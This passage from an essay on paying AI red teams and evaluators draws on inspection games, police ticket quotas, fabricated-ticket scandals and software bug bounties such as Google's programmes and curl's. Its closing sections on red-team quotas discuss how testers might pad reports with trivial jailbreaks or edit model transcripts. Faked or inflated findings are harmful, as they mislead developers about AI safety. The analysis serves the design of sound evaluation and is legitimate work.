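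The floor depends on there being only one inspector, who can hold back without losing detections to a competitor. Buechel and Muehlheusser note that Landes and Posner (1975) found excessive enforcement when private enforcers compete. An open bounty is closer to that case, while a contract with one red team is closer to the single-inspector case. The floor also disappears if the buyer can check the search itself, because the buyer can then tell strict inspectors from lax ones. The 50% figure comes from the simple example and is not an estimate of how many AI systems will have flaws.

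### Inspection games in the laboratory

These models assume that people think several steps ahead. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the simultaneous version with 200 participants. Some were citizens who could steal money from one another, and the others were inspectors who could pay to detect the thieves. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts. They also increased inspections, which should stay the same under the theory.

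Inspectors seem to have reacted directly to their own pay instead of reasoning that citizens would anticipate them. This helps a buyer, since higher payments produced both more searching and fewer violations. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) similarly argues that the paradox about penalties is weaker in practice because people don't fully outguess each other. Professional testers who negotiate their own contracts may be more calculating than laboratory volunteers, so I would not rely heavily on this evidence.

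Baumann and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Paris in 2019, with 447 participants in groups of three. Each group had an enforcer, a potential thief and a potential victim. They each started with 500 points, worth five euros, which they had earned by counting zeros in tables. The enforcer could spend 50 points for a 50% chance of detecting a theft. The thief saw that choice, then decided how much to take from the victim, and kept half of it. A thief who was caught paid a fine of 250 points. In one version the fine went to a charity and enforcers received no reward for detection, and in another the enforcer kept the fine.

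Letting enforcers keep the fine made them about 30 percentage points more likely to pay for detection. Most of the increase came from people with low or middling scores on a questionnaire about offences such as drunk driving and tax evasion. Among those with the highest scores, the reward made no significant difference. The reward therefore also changed the mix of people who enforced. This matters to a buyer worried about invented findings, because pay per finding may attract the testers who need the most checking.

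For a given chance of detection, thieves also seemed more deterred when the enforcer kept the fine, perhaps because they disliked the enforcer ending up richer than they were. This effect was weaker and did not appear in another version of the task. It also depended on a rule that enforcers could never fine an innocent person. In an earlier experiment by Xiao, enforcers profited from punishing anyone, guilty or innocent, and punishment lost much of its influence on behaviour.

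The Paris experiment provides little evidence about rare violations. Under the inspection game formula, an enforcer who cared only about money would pay for detection if at least 40% of thieves were going to steal (50 points divided by half of 250), and about three-quarters did. A selfish thief would have stolen even when facing detection, because the average fine was 125 points and the most a thief could gain was 250. Enforcers therefore never had to keep searching through the long series of empty results that makes pay per finding so risky for a red team.

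### Reputation, duty and bonuses that nobody collects

The basic model leaves out some of the reasons real testers have to search, such as reputation. But empty reports do little to separate good testers from bad ones. With a 2% chance of a flaw, even 50 empty reports in a row lower a client's confidence that a tester is careful only from 50% to about 35%. As flaws become rarer, reputation based on findings weakens just as pay per finding becomes riskier. A reputation for open methods and good documentation would last longer, but clients would have to be able to judge the methods.

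Unlike pay per finding, professional duty doesn't weaken as flaws become rarer, because it attaches to the search itself. In the model that Baumann and colleagues use, enforcers feel some discomfort if they don't do their job, and they act when that discomfort outweighs whatever part of the cost their expected reward doesn't cover. Suppose a tester would pay $20,000 to avoid the guilt of submitting a report without a proper search. The bounty then has to cover only the remaining $10,000 of the search's $30,000 cost, so at a 10% chance of a flaw the minimum payment falls from $500,000 to about $167,000. If the tester would pay $30,000 to avoid the guilt, no bounty is necessary.

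Buechel and Muehlheusser think that such motivation explains why so many inspectors work hard even though they would lose nothing by shirking. That seems right for many AI evaluators, some of whom refuse payment altogether. But a buyer can't easily tell a dutiful tester from one who only sounds dutiful, and in the model with a floor, the two respond to a bounty in opposite ways. A large bounty offered to everyone as a precaution could make the best testers slightly worse.

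Another reply is that a bonus can motivate people even if no one ever collects it. In *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, Park and Song (2025) consider workers on a joint project who can spend resources to check on one another. The employer promises a bonus to anyone who proves that a colleague shirked, but pays it only if the project succeeds.

Suppose two workers each incur a cost of $10,000 to do their task. A worker who shirks still completes it half the time, and the project succeeds only if both tasks are complete. A wage of $21,000 each, paid on success, makes working worthwhile for anyone who expects the other to work, but not for anyone who expects the other to shirk, so both can end up shirking. The employer could prevent this by paying one of them more than $40,000, which makes working worthwhile whatever the other does. The other would still need more than $20,000, bringing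 the total wage bill above $60,000.

Park and Song's scheme keeps the bill at $42,000. Suppose the bonus is $200,000, and checking on the other worker costs $4,000 and exposes shirking half the time. A worker who suspects the other of shirking wants to check, and also to work, because the bonus depends on the project's success. Shirking becomes the worse choice whatever the other worker does. Since both then work, neither has any reason to check, and the employer never pays the bonus. Rahman had earlier concluded that some monitoring must actually take place.

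This is appealing for a buyer who expects mostly empty reports, because the incentive doesn't depend on finding flaws. It could suit two testers who share an engagement and can see each other's logs. But Park and Song's employer can tell whether the project succeeded, which a buyer can't do from an empty report. If the buyer treated every empty report as a success, the testers would collect their wages without searching. If it counted only findings, they would again go unpaid 98.4% of the time. The scheme also needs proof of shirking that a colleague can't fake, and workers who reason as strictly as the model requires, which Rauhut's inspectors did not.

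## Arrest and ticket quotas

A quota is the number of findings an inspector must produce in a given period. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) describes evidence from a lawsuit against the police of Rockford, Michigan, indicating that officers had to make at least two traffic stops per ten-hour shift. The police chief of Windsor, Virginia, reminded officers by email that they had to write at least two tickets an hour during grant-funded shifts. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, about 37% of American police officers said their department had some kind of quota for arrests or tickets, and most of them described it as an informal expectation.

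An honest tester who is paid per finding earns nothing when there is nothing to find. Under a quota, the same tester counts as having failed, because the required number stays the same when there is less to find. Suppose an officer has to write 20 speeding tickets a month. On a road where a careful officer could catch 40 dangerous drivers, the quota is easy to meet, and the officer has no reason to go on after the twentieth ticket. If drivers slow down and only five dangerous ones are left, the officer needs 15 tickets from somewhere else. If the officer's earlier tickets caused the slowdown, the quota punishes the officer for succeeding.

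An officer who is short of a quota can look for people who are easy to ticket, lower the standard for what deserves a ticket, or make tickets up. Officers who mainly wanted to prevent crime might resist doing so and accept a quiet month as good news. Stashko (2023), in *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?*, worked out what each aim would imply for police spending and for racial differences in arrest rates, and compared the predictions with FBI data on American cities. The data fitted a model in which police maximise arrests, but not one in which they minimise crime. This suggests that police would respond to a quota, though it doesn't show that quotas caused the pattern.

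### Easy targets

Police officers in Massachusetts can give a speeding driver a fine or a warning. In *Political Economy at Any Speed*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2007) examined two months of these choices in 2001, covering every town except Boston. Officers fined 30% of drivers stopped in their own town and 51% of drivers from elsewhere. The gap remained after Makowsky and Stratmann accounted for speed, age, sex and race.

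Local officers may have been harder on outsiders because outsiders can't vote against the officials who appoint the police chief. Officers could also have been avoiding work, since a driver who appeals far enough can make the officer come to court, and drivers who live far from the court are less likely to appeal. Officers were harder on drivers from other states than on those from other Massachusetts towns, although neither group could vote locally, and fines became more likely as the distance to the court increased. Officers therefore seem to have been motivated partly by saving themselves work.

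Town finances also affected ticketing. Local officers were 28% more likely to fine drivers in towns where voters had rejected a tax increase. The final version of the paper put the figure at 26%, or 38% for drivers from other states, according to the summary in the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Political Economy at Any Speed*. State troopers, whose pay does not depend on the town's budget, showed no such pattern. This effect did not require a formal quota. Makowsky and Stratmann assume that police chiefs passed the budget pressure on by considering ticket numbers when they evaluated officers.

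The easiest people to ticket are often those least able to object. Officers in North Brunswick, New Jersey, told reporters that colleagues competed to write the most tickets and earned overtime for it. They called one method "hunting at the border", which meant looking for minor violations on roads near the edge of town that many Black and Latino drivers used. *To Serve and Collect*, a national study, found that arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, prostitution and driving under the influence rose with local budget deficits where officials could easily keep the proceeds of seized property.

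American police can often keep part of the cash and property they seize in drug cases. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2004) collected data on these seizures from Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. Police there seized an average of $1.14 per resident a year under state law. Where state law let police keep an extra 10 percentage points of the proceeds, seizures were about 19 cents per resident higher. They were a further 9 cents higher in states where counties did little to take the money back.

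Police who could actually keep the money also made more drug arrests, but a smaller share were for selling drugs and a larger share for possession. In an example from the 1980s, New York City's police set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a motorway, where they could catch buyers carrying cash, instead of the northbound side, where they could catch sellers carrying drugs. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The sharing rules did not change within states during the period, so Baicker and Jacobson were comparing different states, which may have differed in other ways.

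The evidence that counties claw back the money is stronger. For each dollar that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut their own police funding by roughly a dollar the following year, and they cut more when they were short of money. A developer could make the same mistake by paying a red team bonuses for its findings and then negotiating a lower base fee at the next renewal. The red team would soon learn that the bonuses didn't increase its total pay.

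Pursuing easy targets also takes time away from hard ones. Edwards and Rushin cite Goldstein, Sances and You, who found that police departments solve fewer violent and property crimes as they collect a larger share of revenue from fines and fees.

### A lower standard

Officers who have run out of good reasons to stop people can stop them for worse ones. If officers normally begin with the most suspicious people, each additional stop should be less likely to turn up anything illegal. The hit rate, which is the share of stops that do turn something up, should rise when officers make fewer stops. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke tested this in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* using data from 2020, when stops fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and again during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Hit rates generally rose, and changes in crime, in the number of people on the streets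 and in where police worked did not explain the increase.

This suggests that officers give up their least productive stops first. A quota they struggle to meet makes them carry out those stops.

Seattle's police cut back sharply after a federal investigation of the department in 2011, especially on traffic and suspicious-activity stops in minority neighbourhoods. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found no detectable effect on public safety and concluded that the abandoned stops had done very little to reduce crime. That conclusion covers only the stops officers chose to give up, and the ones they kept may have been much more useful.

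McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas* describes body-camera footage of officers processing a woman arrested for drunk driving. One officer worried that she would lose her place on the squad if she didn't "get a DUI", and said she couldn't just conjure one up. The colleague who had stopped the woman replied, "You can. You can." The charges were later dropped, and the arrested woman is suing.

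Penalties for bad arrests can counteract some of this pressure, but the model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* suggests that they can also make officers hold back. The published version, *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), adds an experiment that varied how severely an officer was reprimanded for punishing the innocent. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments and raised civilians' incomes without changing the amount of crime. This is encouraging for a buyer who wants to penalise testers for reports that fail verification, although the officers in the experiment had no quota to meet.

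### Fabrication

Some police officers have gone further and blamed real crimes on the wrong people. Adamson and Rentschler quote a *Miami Herald* report on an internal inquiry, ordered in 2014, in which an officer described an instruction to arrest Black people with criminal records and blame them for the town's unsolved burglaries. The officer said the aim was a clearance rate of 100%, with every case recorded as solved.

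In Connecticut, a newspaper investigation exposed four state troopers who had created fake tickets, with no driver involved, for personal gain, according to the Wilton Bulletin (2023). Auditors then checked the force's ticket records from 2014 to 2021 and found at least 26,000 tickets with no matching traffic stop, submitted by 387 troopers and constables. They estimated that the total could be as high as 58,533. Northeastern University's *Connecticut State Police issued 26000 fake traffic tickets over eight years* reports that the apparent motive was to seem more productive and be in line for perks and promotions. The records also distorted the state's data on racial profiling by making it look as though troopers had ticketed more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they had.

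Connecticut bans ticket quotas but lets police departments use ticket numbers to evaluate officers, as long as they also use other measures.

The governor asked Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how widespread the problem was and whether officers had acted deliberately. In her February 2024 report, she attributed most of the false records to data-entry mistakes and other mishaps, according to Newsday (2024). She referred seven officers to internal affairs and found that another 74 were "not likely" to have committed misconduct. One of the seven may have recorded verbal warnings as tickets to look more productive to his supervisors, according to News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*. Other unmatched tickets were genuine but of a kind the state's infractions database doesn't include. CT Mirror also mentions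 connection problems with the terminals and ticket printers in patrol cars.

Ken Barone, who led the audit, told Connecticut Public (2024) that Daly had confirmed its findings. The audit had identified 26,000 unmatched records with "a high likelihood of being false or inaccurate", and Daly agreed that they were unmatched. Barone and Daly can both be right, since a typing error can make a record inaccurate. Northeastern went beyond the evidence when it called all 26,000 tickets fake. The newspaper investigation found that four troopers had invented tickets on purpose, and Daly suspected seven more officers. These cases are serious, but they involve far fewer than 387 officers.

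The case is still a warning to anyone who pays by the count. The false records went back as far as 2014, and the force seems not to have noticed the scale of the problem until outsiders compared two sets of records. For most of that time, a trooper who invented a ticket ran very little risk of being caught, because supervisors saw the number of tickets but not the drivers. Daly's recommendations included closer supervision and more auditing by the force itself.

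### Banning quotas

At least 22 American states have banned police quotas in some form, but New York's experience shows that a ban can change little. In 2008, officers in New York City began secretly recording supervisors who threatened to discipline them for writing too few tickets or stopping too few people. The state responded in 2010 by extending its ban on ticket quotas to cover arrests and stops. The police department's chief of patrol then advised supervisors that the law only prohibited them from discussing specific numerical targets or punishing officers who missed one. Supervisors continued to judge officers by their numbers, now called "performance goals", and a federal judge found it difficult to see how these differed from quotas.

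Edwards and Rushin examined almost four million pedestrian stops in the city. The number of stops barely changed in the first quarters after the new law. It collapsed starting around 2012, when thousands of people protested against the stops and a lawsuit over them went to trial.

Edwards and Rushin also studied highway patrols in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, which introduced or tightened bans on ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. They compared the change in each state with the change over the same period in six states without a ban. After the bans, the share of stops that ended in a ticket rose by five to seven percentage points relative to the other states, from an average of about 44%. If quotas had been producing unnecessary tickets, tickets should have become less common.

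The quality of the stops may have improved. Only Illinois and Rhode Island had data on contraband, such as drugs or illegal weapons. Officers in the comparison states found contraband in about six stops per thousand, and quota bans were associated with three to five more per thousand. Edwards and Rushin call this a small effect in practice. The absolute increase is small, but it is at least 50% of the rate in the comparison states.

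These results are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the patrols' supervisors used quotas before the bans. Some departments may also have changed their practices before the laws passed. The laws were also narrow, since Tennessee and Rhode Island still let supervisors consider ticket numbers alongside other measures. Illinois let them count "points of contact", which include traffic stops and arrests.

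Edwards and Rushin suggest that the practices that replaced quotas may have been just as bad. Some departments publish each officer's numbers internally to encourage competition. This could easily produce more tickets than a quota does, because officers can stop once they meet a fixed target but have a reason to keep writing tickets when they are competing with colleagues. Edwards and Rushin recommend that states ban this practice too.

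A stricter law took effect in Ohio on 30 September 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Are Police Really Pulling You Over to Hit a Quota?*. It prohibits police agencies from setting or even suggesting numerical targets for tickets or arrests in evaluations, promotions or discipline, according to Particle.news' *Ohio's Ban on Police Ticket and Arrest Quotas Takes Effect*. Officers can complain anonymously, and the state attorney general must investigate within a year. This deals with a weakness of the older bans, most of which left officers or their unions to sue. One of Edwards and Rushin's methods used three years of data before and after each ban, so a similar test of Ohio's law won't be possible until late 2028.

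Grant money can also undermine bans on quotas. At least 20 states make some police grants depend on traffic stop quotas, according to FWD.us, a group that campaigns for criminal justice and immigration reform.

### The case for counting

Supervisors use ticket and arrest counts because they can't watch officers all day, and a timesheet doesn't show whether an officer spent a shift patrolling a busy road or parked behind a warehouse. A low count is stronger evidence of shirking when offences are common. Suppose drivers commit offences at random and a diligent officer writes an average of 20 tickets a month. That officer has a 0.5% chance of writing fewer than ten, so a total of six is strong evidence of shirking.

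| Average tickets a month for a diligent officer | Chance that a diligent officer writes none |
|---|---|
| 20 | practically zero |
| 2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

An officer who typically finds one offence in ten months is much like the careful tester in the running example, who hands in an empty report 92% of the time. A minimum count would mostly punish them for bad luck.

More enforcement can also prevent harm, even when the motive for it is money. *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (Makowsky and Stratmann 2008) uses data from 338 Massachusetts towns over almost two years. Police write more tickets where people drive dangerously, so places with more tickets also have more crashes, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Makowsky and Stratmann therefore needed a reason for writing more tickets that was unrelated to dangerous driving, and they found one in town budgets. Towns that ask voters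 to approve an extra tax increase are usually short of money, and their police tend to write more tickets, particularly when the requested increase is large.

With this method, Makowsky and Stratmann estimated that 100 extra tickets led to about 14 fewer crashes and six fewer injuries. The results for deaths were inconclusive. These effects are large for an average town with 37 crashes a month, but 100 extra tickets would more than double that town's monthly total of 82. The method assumes that a budget crisis affects crashes only through tickets. A town that is short of money might also neglect its roads, which would cause more crashes and make tickets look less effective than they are. They accounted for road spending as far as they could.

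Police who were partly raising revenue, and who targeted outsiders to do it, still seem to have made the roads safer. This is the best evidence for counts, and it is hard to reconcile with Seattle, where officers gave up many stops with no detectable harm. The difference may be partly that Campbell's conclusion is about crime, while Makowsky and Stratmann measured crashes. A speeding ticket penalises behaviour that causes crashes, so even one that is easy to issue may persuade a driver to slow down. Stopping a pedestrian who is carrying nothing illegal does not penalise any crime. A quota is therefore easier to defend when each item counted is useful in itself.

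### Ten findings per engagement

Suppose a developer tells a red team to deliver ten findings per engagement. The table shows what happens if a careful search detects 80% of serious flaws, as in the running example.

| Serious flaws in the system | Serious flaws a careful tester finds, on average | Other findings needed to reach ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | none |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | about 9 |
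| 0 | 0 | 10 |

A red team that is short of its quota can make up the difference with easy targets. Getting a model to swear or write a mildly insulting poem is usually much easier than getting past its safeguards on biological weapons. The team can also lower its standards, by reporting an answer as dangerous when the same information is in school chemistry books, or by rewording one jailbreak ten times and counting each version. Or it can edit a transcript to show the model saying something it never said.

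A tester who edits a transcript takes a bigger risk than an officer who invents a traffic ticket, because the buyer can usually run the attack again. One attempt may not be enough, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A genuine jailbreak that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, but only about a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A buyer who makes 20 attempts will therefore probably catch a tester who invents a jailbreak, with little risk of wrongly accusing an honest one.

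Re-running attacks doesn't stop testers from padding their reports with trivial or repetitive findings. A trivial flaw reproduces as reliably as a serious one, and ten rewordings of the same jailbreak will all work. To catch padding, the buyer has to judge how serious each finding is and whether it is new, which takes expertise and leaves more room for dispute. Requiring ten *serious* findings would put pressure on testers to inflate severity ratings, and if the system has only two serious flaws, honest work can't produce ten.

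Padding a report with trivial findings also takes time away from the search. If a tester's time costs $1,500 a day, the $30,000 careful search in the running example lasts 20 days. Documenting ten trivial findings at half a day each would take five of those days. A careless tester can write up the same ten findings and skip the rest of the search, so the quota does little to help the buyer tell careful testers from careless ones. The padded report may contain no more information about the flaw the buyer cares about than an empty one.

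A quota would be even less suitable for a dangerous capability evaluation. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, an evaluator who has to report ten dangerous abilities can only exaggerate harmless ones. A false alarm could delay a release or lead the developer to add safeguards that block legitimate scientists. After a few false alarms, the developer might also take later reports less seriously, including correct ones.

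The Massachusetts results give little support for quotas on red-team findings. A ticket for a minor offence can still slow a driver down, but a report that a model wrote a rude poem does not fix a gap in its safeguards on biological weapons. Trivial findings might make a product team more careful in general, but they might equally teach it to fix whatever testers report most often, which under a quota would be whatever is easiest to find.

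A buyer who wants a minimum amount of work could set the quota on the search instead, such as a number of attack methods, independent attempts or hours of expert time. Unlike a quota of findings, this is achievable even when the system has no flaws. It is close to the flexible assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, which end when evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests. Testers could still choose easy methods, make half-hearted attempts or falsify their logs, so the buyer would have to check the quality of the work as well as the amount.

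## Software bug bounties as bugs become scarce

A bug bounty is an open or invited offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they find in a company's software. Nobody commits to a number of hours or findings. Google runs one of the largest schemes, which paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. A hunter, someone who looks for bugs in the hope of a bounty, sends in a report. Google's security engineers then triage it, judging how good the report is and how serious the flaw is, and pass anything real to the team responsible for the product. One report can lead to several bugs, but most lead to none. Engineers merge duplicates, and reviewers set the reward using a published table of maximums for each type of flaw. They may pay less if the attack works only in unusual conditions, or add a bonus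 for an excellent report.

Bounty hunters who find no bugs usually don't submit a report, so when submissions stop, the company can't tell whether 500 hunters searched and failed or nobody tried. When a contractor reports no findings, the buyer at least knows it hired someone to look.

### Why hunters move on

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes paid between December 2013 and February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of their launch, followed by a long decline. On average, the number of finds per week fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the programme's age, so a programme ten times as old produces about 40% as many. In a few programmes, such as Twitter's, hunters kept finding bugs at an almost constant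 rate.

Rewards tend to rise as a hunter finds more bugs in the same programme, presumably because the later ones are harder to find or more serious. Maillart and colleagues asked whether they rise fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If *k* is the number of bugs a hunter has found in a programme, their total reward grows roughly as *k*^1.40, but the frequency of reaching *k* falls as *k*^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45. For a hunter who spreads the work over many programmes, the exponents are 1.24 and −1.05, so the expected payoff rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. The table compares ten finds with one in each case.

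| | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward for ten finds, relative to one | 25 times | 17 times |
| How often hunters reach ten finds, relative to one | 1/71 | 1/11 |
| Expected payoff, relative to one | 0.35 | 1.5 |

So hunters do better by moving between programmes, and they seem to act on this. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes each received about 1.2 fewer reports. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, perhaps because most of their hunters who were willing to move had already left.

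Maillart and colleagues explain the decline by differences among hunters. Each hunter's skills and habits of thought help them find some bugs and not others. Once they have found those, the rest are much harder for them but may be easy for somebody else. In the data, the number of bugs found grows slightly faster than the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters finds about 2.1 times as many bugs. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting new hunters instead of keeping those who have already done well, and to publicise major software updates, which bring new bugs.

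The explanation is plausible, but the data can't fully establish it. Nobody recorded how long hunters searched, and a hunter who leaves for a better-paid programme looks the same as one who has run out of ideas. Programmes with many bugs may also attract many hunters, which would produce the same relationship between the two. When reports fall, a buyer can't easily tell whether bugs are running out or hunters are losing interest.

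One way to keep hunters interested is to let the reward rise until someone claims it. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward starts at a base amount and increases steadily, and only the first person to report a bug collects it. This is useful when flaws are rare because the buyer can set the reward without knowing how rare they are. A high reward that nobody has claimed is also some evidence of how hard the system is to break, much as FAR.AI's $14,000 was for jailbreaks. But a hunter who finds a flaw early has a reason to wait for a higher reward, and only the fear that a rival will report it first limits the delay. With two or three qualified hunters, that fear might be weak, and the flaw would stay open while the hunter waits.

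### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which it had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive services, known as Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who all work at Google or have a post there, used the company's internal records to see how bug hunters responded. They found that 487 people reported 957 distinct security bugs from January 2023 to December 2024.

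Hunters found about 13 more bugs a month after the change (95% confidence interval: 4 to 22), and the totals imply a rise from roughly 37 to 50. Wang and colleagues report an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in the average reward. It was 0.206 for all bugs, so a 10% increase in pay would bring about 2% more bugs. For Tier 0 bugs, it was 7.24.

| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
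|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | about 37 → 50 | | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 → 5.66 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The Tier 0 elasticity of 7.24 is too uncertain to base a budget on. It comes from six bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If hunters had found two more in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 5. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, which could account for some of the increase. Some increase still seems very likely, since even the bottom of the interval is far above the figure for all bugs.

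The low overall elasticity is closer to the earlier estimate by Sridhar and Ng, who used HackerOne's data and put it at about 0.1 to 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.206, a company that wanted twice as many bugs would have to pay nearly six times as much for each, if the relationship held that far. But Wang and colleagues measured what Google actually paid, which depends on the kind of bugs that come in as well as on the published reward table. In two other Google programmes whose tables did not change, the average reward rose by 76%. If better bugs push up the average, hunters can seem less responsive to the published rewards than they really are.

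The overall increase is also somewhat doubtful. In October 2024, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs, which made up nearly half of the total, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 bugs and in reports of exceptional quality remained.

Who found the bugs helps to explain this pattern. People who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer bugs overall than they used to, but more of the valuable ones. The number of newcomers hardly changed, though the new group included several unusually productive people. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of hunter. Some come across a bug while doing other work and will report it for any reasonable sum. Others hunt for a living, and a higher reward can draw them to harder targets or away from other companies.

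For a buyer of AI red-teaming, these results are fairly good news about paying per finding. A large reward for the most serious flaws seems to attract the right people without bringing in many new ones. Google also paid only about $17,600 for each additional Tier 0 bug, far less than the advertised maximum. But these bugs existed, and hunters could find them once they thought it worth trying. Wang and colleagues had no data on how many bugs remained in Google's systems, so their results don't show how hunters behave when there is almost nothing left to find. They also followed the hunters for no more than six months after the change, which is a short time for hunters to become discouraged.

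### Paying before the search

In January 2015, Google responded to the growing scarcity of bugs by introducing Vulnerability Research Grants, which paid some hunters before they started work, whether or not they then found anything. According to iTnews' *Google pays up front for bug hunting*, Google security engineer Eduardo Vela Nava said that the existing bounty and the company's own security work had been so successful that new flaws were increasingly difficult to find. The grants are the closest precedent for paying AI testers who may find nothing.

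Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* list four kinds of grant:

| What the hunter examines | Amount |
|---|---|
| Newly launched products and features | $500 to $3,133.70 |
| Particularly sensitive products | $1,337 to $3,133.70 |
| Whether the fix for a recent flaw really works | $1,337 to $3,133.70 |
| Ways to abuse a product that are not ordinary security flaws | $500 to $3,133.70 |

Google added the last kind of grant later, after its bounty for abuse had brought in more than 1,000 valid bugs in three years (Hupa, Henson and Straka, 2021, *Announcing New Abuse Research Grants Program*). It had also temporarily expanded the grants during the pandemic (Hupa, 2020, *Research Grants to support Google VRP Bug Hunters during COVID-19*).

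A hunter who finds a flaw can claim the normal bounty as well as the grant, and finding nothing doesn't affect the chance of another grant. Google expects empty results to be common, and says it benefits from "knowing about products were [sic] finding bugs was hard". At the end, it asks hunters to fill in a survey about what they examined, so it can see which products have had a lot of outside scrutiny. This comes close to treating an empty result as worth paying for, but the survey is optional, and without it Google learns very little from a hunter who reports no bugs.

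The grants are also small. At the $1,500 a day assumed earlier for a tester's time, the largest standard grant pays for about two days, while the careful search in the running example takes 20 days. Google doesn't specify how long a hunter should work and says only that the grant's amount and topic should give a rough idea.

A larger grant of $30,000 would cover the careful search in the running example, so a small firm could afford to do the work. But like any fixed fee, it would give a careless tester no reason to take more care, so the bounty would still have to be as large as without the grant.

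Google deals with this mainly by choosing whom to pay. The grants are for its best and most frequent hunters and for invited experts, with priority for people who have already earned bounties. They have shown that they can find bugs, and probably that they like looking for them. This seems sensible, and it avoids the earlier problem that testers can't build a record of findings on systems with hardly any flaws. Google's hunters build theirs where bugs are more common, and they have plenty of opportunities to do so. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. An AI developer could similarly choose testers who had broken weaker models and pay them in advance to attack a stronger one.

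Hunters' past finds are still an imperfect guide to how hard they will work now. A hunter who was careful when bugs were common might put less work into a grant, knowing that finding nothing carries no penalty. Newcomers with unfamiliar methods would also have trouble qualifying, even though Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that they are the most likely to find what others have missed.

It is hard to know how well the grants have worked. The rules don't include figures for how many Google has awarded or how many led to a bug. Wang and colleagues removed bugs found under grants from their data, so their elasticities don't measure the grants' effect. They do say that a large grant Google offered to a small group of its top hunters in December 2024 drew those hunters away from their usual bounty work. That suggests money paid in advance can direct experts to a chosen target, though the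 targets they leave get less of their attention.

### When reports became cheap

By 2026, AI had made it much easier to search software for bugs, and easier still to write a report claiming to have found one. Companies still needed people to check those reports.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads the small team that maintains it. In *The pressure*, a post on his blog (daniel.haxx.se), he puts the number of curl installations at perhaps 30 billion, in everything from phones to cars.

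The curl project started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, later paid the rewards. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats*, these were roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. At the time of that post, the project had received 477 reports and confirmed about 15% of them as security flaws. The average reward was $1,220.

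The share of valid reports fell below 5% in 2025. Many reports were what Stenberg called AI slop, meaning confident, detailed descriptions of flaws that did not exist. He thought people were also doing worse than before, and that some were more interested in making a bug sound terrible than in getting it fixed. He also considered whether hunters had found the easy bugs in the first five years.

Suppose a hunter can produce such a report in ten minutes with AI, and it has a 1% chance of earning $1,220. On average, the hunter makes $12 per report, or about $73 an hour. If the project's volunteers need a total of five hours to assess each report, they spend 500 hours for every real flaw reported this way. At the old rate of 15%, they would have spent about 33 hours. Verification protects the buyer from paying for a false finding, as the running example assumes, but somebody still has to spend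 time verifying.

People often suggested to Stenberg that curl should charge hunters a fee per report. A $50 fee would stop the hunter in this example, while a hunter with an even chance of being right would still expect to earn $560. The fee is a small version of the bond that Becker and Stigler considered for law enforcers. It suits a bounty better than a contract, because an invalid bug report is some evidence of carelessness, whereas a contractor's report of finding nothing is not. Stenberg rejected the idea because taking payments from people all over the world is complicated, some would dispute the charges, and a fee would also put off people with real flaws to report.

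He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 instead. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000.

### curl without the money

At first, the decision seemed to work. On 25 February or shortly before, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the number of reports had fallen substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so he couldn't be sure which change was responsible. GitHub's system suited the project poorly, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

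The reports then returned, and they were better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The team was again confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, and many of the others described real bugs that were not security problems. Almost all the hunters were using AI.

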